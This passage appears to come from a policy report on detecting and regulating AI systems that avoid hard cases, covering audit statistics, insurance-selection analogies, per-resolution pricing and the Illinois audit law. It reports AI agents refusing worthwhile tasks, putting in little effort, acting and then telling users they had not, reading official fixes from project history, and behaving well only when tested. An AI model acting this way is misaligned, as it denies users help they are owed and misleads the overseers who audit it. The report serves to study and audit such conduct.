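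Most of these agents already err towards acting, so a refusal penalty could make their more common mistake worse. An agent that has not noticed the conflicting dates cannot tell the two tasks apart, so a penalty that makes it more willing to act will affect both. Noticing the problem is not always enough, either. When the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of the agents' failures came after that reason had appeared in a tool's output.

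In the Abstain-R1 experiment, a refusal penalty of 0.5 made the model attempt more of the answerable questions, but also more of the unanswerable ones. If each answerable question had been paired with an unanswerable one, and the model's results on the two were independent, it would have handled about 53% of pairs correctly without the penalty and 49% with it. An auditor who looked only at the answerable questions would have reported a large improvement.

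Successive models differ in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at declining than their predecessors, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at declining. They did not study how the companies trained these models, so refusal penalties may not have contributed to these changes.

Agents in the benchmark should decline a task because something is wrong with it, such as missing information or a broken tool, and not because they are likely to fail. The benchmark therefore does not measure hard-case avoidance directly, but an auditor could build pairs of hard tasks that would. In one task, a test fails about once in fifty runs and the agent has everything it needs to trace the fault. In the other, the fault lies in a system the agent has no permission to open.

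The auditor would also need a record of the agent's actions. In 115 (2.6%) of the runs on tasks that agents should have declined, the agent carried out the action and then told the user that it had not. An auditor who read only the replies would have counted these runs as correct refusals.

### Comparing cases of equal difficulty

To show that a system avoids hard cases, an auditor has to know which cases were worth attempting. One method is to have the system try each case several times with refusal ruled out, and use its success rate as an estimate of *p*. The case was worth attempting if *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm from a failure. In the worked example, forced attempts at the 30 declined cases would produce about 12 successes, which users missed because the system refused. But if the system puts little effort into forced attempts, its refusals will look justified.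 The auditor can check for this by running other companies' systems on the same cases.

The next step is to compare two groups of cases that have the same *p* and *c* and differ only in something that should not affect whether the system tries. For example, only one group's failures might count towards the company's published success rate. Or one group could go to the current version of the model and the other to an earlier version that solves such cases equally often. If the system accepts fewer cases in one group, difficulty cannot explain the difference.

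The number of cases needed depends on the size of the difference. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the acceptance rates in the two groups. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a real difference 80% of the time and to raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is none. Each group then needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[a_1(1-a_1) + a_2(1-a_2)]}{(a_1-a_2)^2}$$

cases. Detecting a fall in acceptance from 90% to 80% takes 196 cases per group, or about 200. A fall to 85% takes about 680, and a fall to 88% about 3,800. These have to be different cases, because running 20 cases ten times each reveals little about the rest of the system's work.

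An auditor who tests many kinds of work is likely to raise a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one is 64% even if the system never avoids anything. A single suspicious result is therefore a reason to test again with new cases before imposing a fine.

Acceptance rates alone would not reveal whether the system accepts cases but puts little effort into them. Suppose it accepts 180 of 200 cases in each of the two groups, and *p* is 0.4 for every case. With honest effort, it should solve about 72 in each group. If it solves 72 in one and 45 in the other, it is probably trying less hard in the second, and 200 cases per group would usually be enough to detect that difference too.

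### What such comparisons miss

Health regulators have tried to detect similar selection by insurers. Van de Ven, van Vliet and van Kleef (2016), in *How can the regulator show evidence of (no) risk selection*, begin with an obvious measure, an insurer's actual costs minus the costs that the risk-equalization formula predicts. An insurer with lower costs than predicted may have attracted unusually healthy customers, but it may also be efficient. Likewise, an AI system's high success rate on the cases it takes could reflect either selection or skill.

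They separated selection from efficiency by studying about 500,000 people in the Netherlands who changed insurer on 1 January 2009. For people joining an insurer, they used costs from the year before, and for people leaving, costs from the year after. Each time, another insurer was managing the person's care, so the studied insurer's own efficiency could not affect the figures. Most insurers showed significant selection. The insurer with the clearest selection gained customers for whom the formula paid 201 euros a year too much on average, and lost customers for whom it paid 192 euros too little.

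An auditor could apply this method to AI by giving a second system both the cases the first one accepted and those it declined. If the scoring program rated all the cases equally hard but the second system does much worse on the declined ones, the first system has been picking the easier cases. The first system's skill does not affect this comparison. The auditor would still need to know *p* and *c* to decide whether the refusals were unjustified.

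Van de Ven and colleagues warn that their measures underestimate selection for several reasons, all of which could apply to AI:

- Opposite kinds of selection can cancel out. A system might take on too many hopeless legal questions and too few hard programming jobs, and have a normal acceptance rate overall.
- An insurer may offer several plans that attract different people, which company-wide figures hide. An AI company may likewise sell several models, or several settings of one model.
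- If all insurers select equally well, they end up with similar customers and no insurer stands out. If every company's system avoids the same hard cases, comparing the companies will reveal nothing.

Because of these gaps, they also recommend looking for indirect signs. A regulator can send "mystery" applicants, some healthy and some chronically ill, and compare how insurers treat them. It can also interview specialists and patient groups, and give insurers' employees a way to report bad practices. Mystery applicants would be much cheaper with an AI system, since an auditor can submit thousands of invented requests.

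Testing cannot prove that an insurer does not select among customers, because it could favour any number of groups in any number of ways. Likewise, a clean audit of an AI system would apply only to the kinds of work the auditor tested. Van de Ven and colleagues advise regulators to concentrate on the kinds of selection with the greatest expected harm. For AI, that would mean giving refusals by medical assistants priority over most refusals by coding assistants.

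### Effort that the buyer cannot judge

An auditor might try to detect too little effort by measuring how much computation the system uses. Many models now have a setting for how much they reason before and during a task, and providers charge for the reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes this reasoning as a credence good, a service whose buyers cannot tell how much they needed even after seeing the result. A user who asks a model to fix a bug does not know whether half the reasoning would have been enough if the fix works, or whether more would have helped if it doesn't.

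The researchers ran eight models at different settings on four sets of tasks. At higher settings, the models often solved more tasks overall but failed some they had solved at lower settings. On 89 computing tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at its "xhigh" setting solved five that it had failed at "high" and failed eight that it had solved. The researchers ran each of these tasks only once per setting, so chance may explain many of the reversals.

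Extra computation was often wasted. On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Some of the extra computation went into finding existing answers. On one set of programming tasks, the project's history contained the official fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

The size of a bill is therefore poor evidence of whether a system made an honest attempt or avoided the work. An auditor would learn more by checking for specific actions that the job required, such as opening all 80 files that a user wanted checked. Sun and colleagues also tested a method that an auditor could adapt, which starts at the lowest effort setting and moves to a higher one only after a check shows that the attempt failed. It solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting. If an auditor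 reran a system's failed tasks several times at higher effort and many succeeded, users would be missing out on solutions because of the company's default setting.

### Who profits from avoidance

A company that can detect avoidance may still have no reason to correct it, depending partly on how customers pay. The table lists the incentives under three common payment arrangements.

| Payment | What can be profitable on a hard case |
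|---|---|
| Flat monthly fee | Refusing or making little effort, because an attempt adds costs but no revenue |
| Per unit of computation | A long attempt, whether or not it succeeds |
| Per resolved case | A cheap answer that stops the customer from asking again |

Payment per resolved case looks like the best protection for the customer, but much depends on what counts as resolved. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) sets out the terms for Fin, a customer-service agent sold by the software company Intercom. A business pays $0.99 when its customer confirms that Fin's answer helped, or leaves the conversation without asking for more help. Intercom therefore also charges when a frustrated customer gives up without saying so. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. For businesses that use other companies' help-desk software, 24 hours of silence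 counts as a resolution.

What Intercom charges when Fin passes a customer to a human depends on the reason. If Fin cannot answer, or the customer asks for a person, the business normally pays nothing. If the business has set up a procedure that ends with a handoff to its staff, completing it costs $0.99, the same as a resolution. Intercom also charges nothing when Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, which removes one reward for unnecessary questions. But Sher says that a conversation still counts as resolved if the customer asks for a person, Fin has been set to collect information first, and the customer goes silent instead of supplying it.

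Suppose a vendor with similar terms faces a hard case with *p* at 0.4. A serious attempt costs it $0.40 in computation, and a useless stock answer costs $0.02. A fifth of the customers who get no useful answer leave for good without asking for more help.

| Response | Chance of being paid | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the customer to a human | 0% | $0.00 |
| Serious attempt | 52% | $0.11 |
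| Stock answer | 20% | $0.18 |

The stock answer is the most profitable, although it never solves the problem. A serious attempt would be more profitable if it cost less than about $0.34, so cheaper computation would weaken this incentive. These costs are invented. Fin's terms do show that a vendor can earn as much from a customer who gives up as from one it has helped, but not that Intercom trains its agent to give poor answers.

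The business that deploys the agent usually wants its customers to get help, and can cancel the contract if they don't. But its interests can differ from theirs. A shop saves money when a customer with a complicated refund claim gives up, so it may not object to an agent that handles such claims badly.

Competition corrects some avoidance without a regulator. Cursor changed its reward when Composer began putting off risky edits, and Anthropic reversed its changes to Claude Code after users complained. In both cases the avoidance was frequent enough to measure, and the customers were programmers who could recognize poor work and switch to other products. Someone who asks a medical AI assistant just once about an unusual symptom is much less likely to realize that a better answer was possible.

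### Sanctions outside, training inside

A regulator could measure avoidance from outside and fine the developer in proportion to it, while the developer decides whether to change the reward, the prompt or the product. The regulator would not have to design a training method, and the developer would have a reason to use what it knows about its own model. Regular audits would also allow smaller fines by making detection more likely. If an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a pattern of avoidance, the fine needs to exceed only 1.25 times the developer's gain to deter avoidance, compared with 20 times when the chance is 5%.

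*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a similar combination for AI agents that might break the law on behalf of their users. They argue that in many settings, liability and fines can discourage companies from building or using such agents. For high-stakes uses, they would also require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it. Their main example is government, where legal immunities often prevent people from suing.

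Under this approach, a coding assistant that avoided hard cases would face only fines afterward, while a medical assistant would first have to show that it attempts the cases worth attempting and declines the others. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to obey laws that already exist for people, such as criminal law, but those laws would not prevent avoidance because most forbid harmful acts and few require anyone to attempt a difficult task. A law-abiding agent could still turn away every hard case unless it had a duty like the one EMTALA places on hospitals.

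The main objection is that companies will train their models to pass the audit. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which agents behave lawfully during an evaluation but not when oversight weakens. The paper cites research in which models recognized a test and adjusted their behaviour. A model could also behave better in an audit without recognizing it, if the company trained it on cases resembling the audit and neglected the rest.

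Training a model to handle audit cases well does little harm if the cases are a fair sample of real work, since the model will also serve users better. The danger is greater if the audit is narrow or its cases become known. The software that Liu and colleagues built can generate new pairs of tasks whenever an auditor needs them, and three human reviewers judged between 94% and 98% of a sample to be well designed. However, tasks from the same software may still share a recognizable style.

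An auditor should compare audit results with ordinary use. Suppose a system accepts 95% of worthwhile cases in the audit but only 80% of comparable cases from ordinary customers. With about 72 cases from each source, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To get the ordinary cases, the auditor would need either access to the company's records or test accounts that look like those of real customers. The auditor should also compare the share of cases solved, because a system trained only to accept more cases could accept them and then make little effort to solve them.

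### What the new audit laws cover

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law, SB 315, requires annual audits from 2028, but they need not examine cases that AI systems refused. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California and New York have similar safety laws without the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, so anything they leave out may go unregulated across the country.

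According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law addresses catastrophic risk. This means incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, serious crimes committed by an AI system without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. An assistant that declines thousands of worthwhile repairs falls far outside that definition. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer complied with the law, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's methods and possible conflicts of interest. Latham & Watkins list no requirement to report on refusals, effort or results for users who were turned away.

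Those users could not sue under the law either, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law's whistle-blower protection covers reports of violations and of catastrophic danger, so it would not protect an engineer who revealed that a company was ignoring unjustified refusals.

Some of the law's rules would still suit an audit of avoidance. Auditors must be financially independent of the developer, and the developer cannot make their payment depend on the result. They can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of their findings within 30 days. Legislators could also require developers to give auditors records of the model's refusals and let them run matched cases on the model.

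Such an amendment would still not cover many companies that have a motive for avoidance. The audit duty applies only to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company could build a customer-service or medical assistant on one of those models, write the assistant's instructions and charge for each resolved case without needing an audit.
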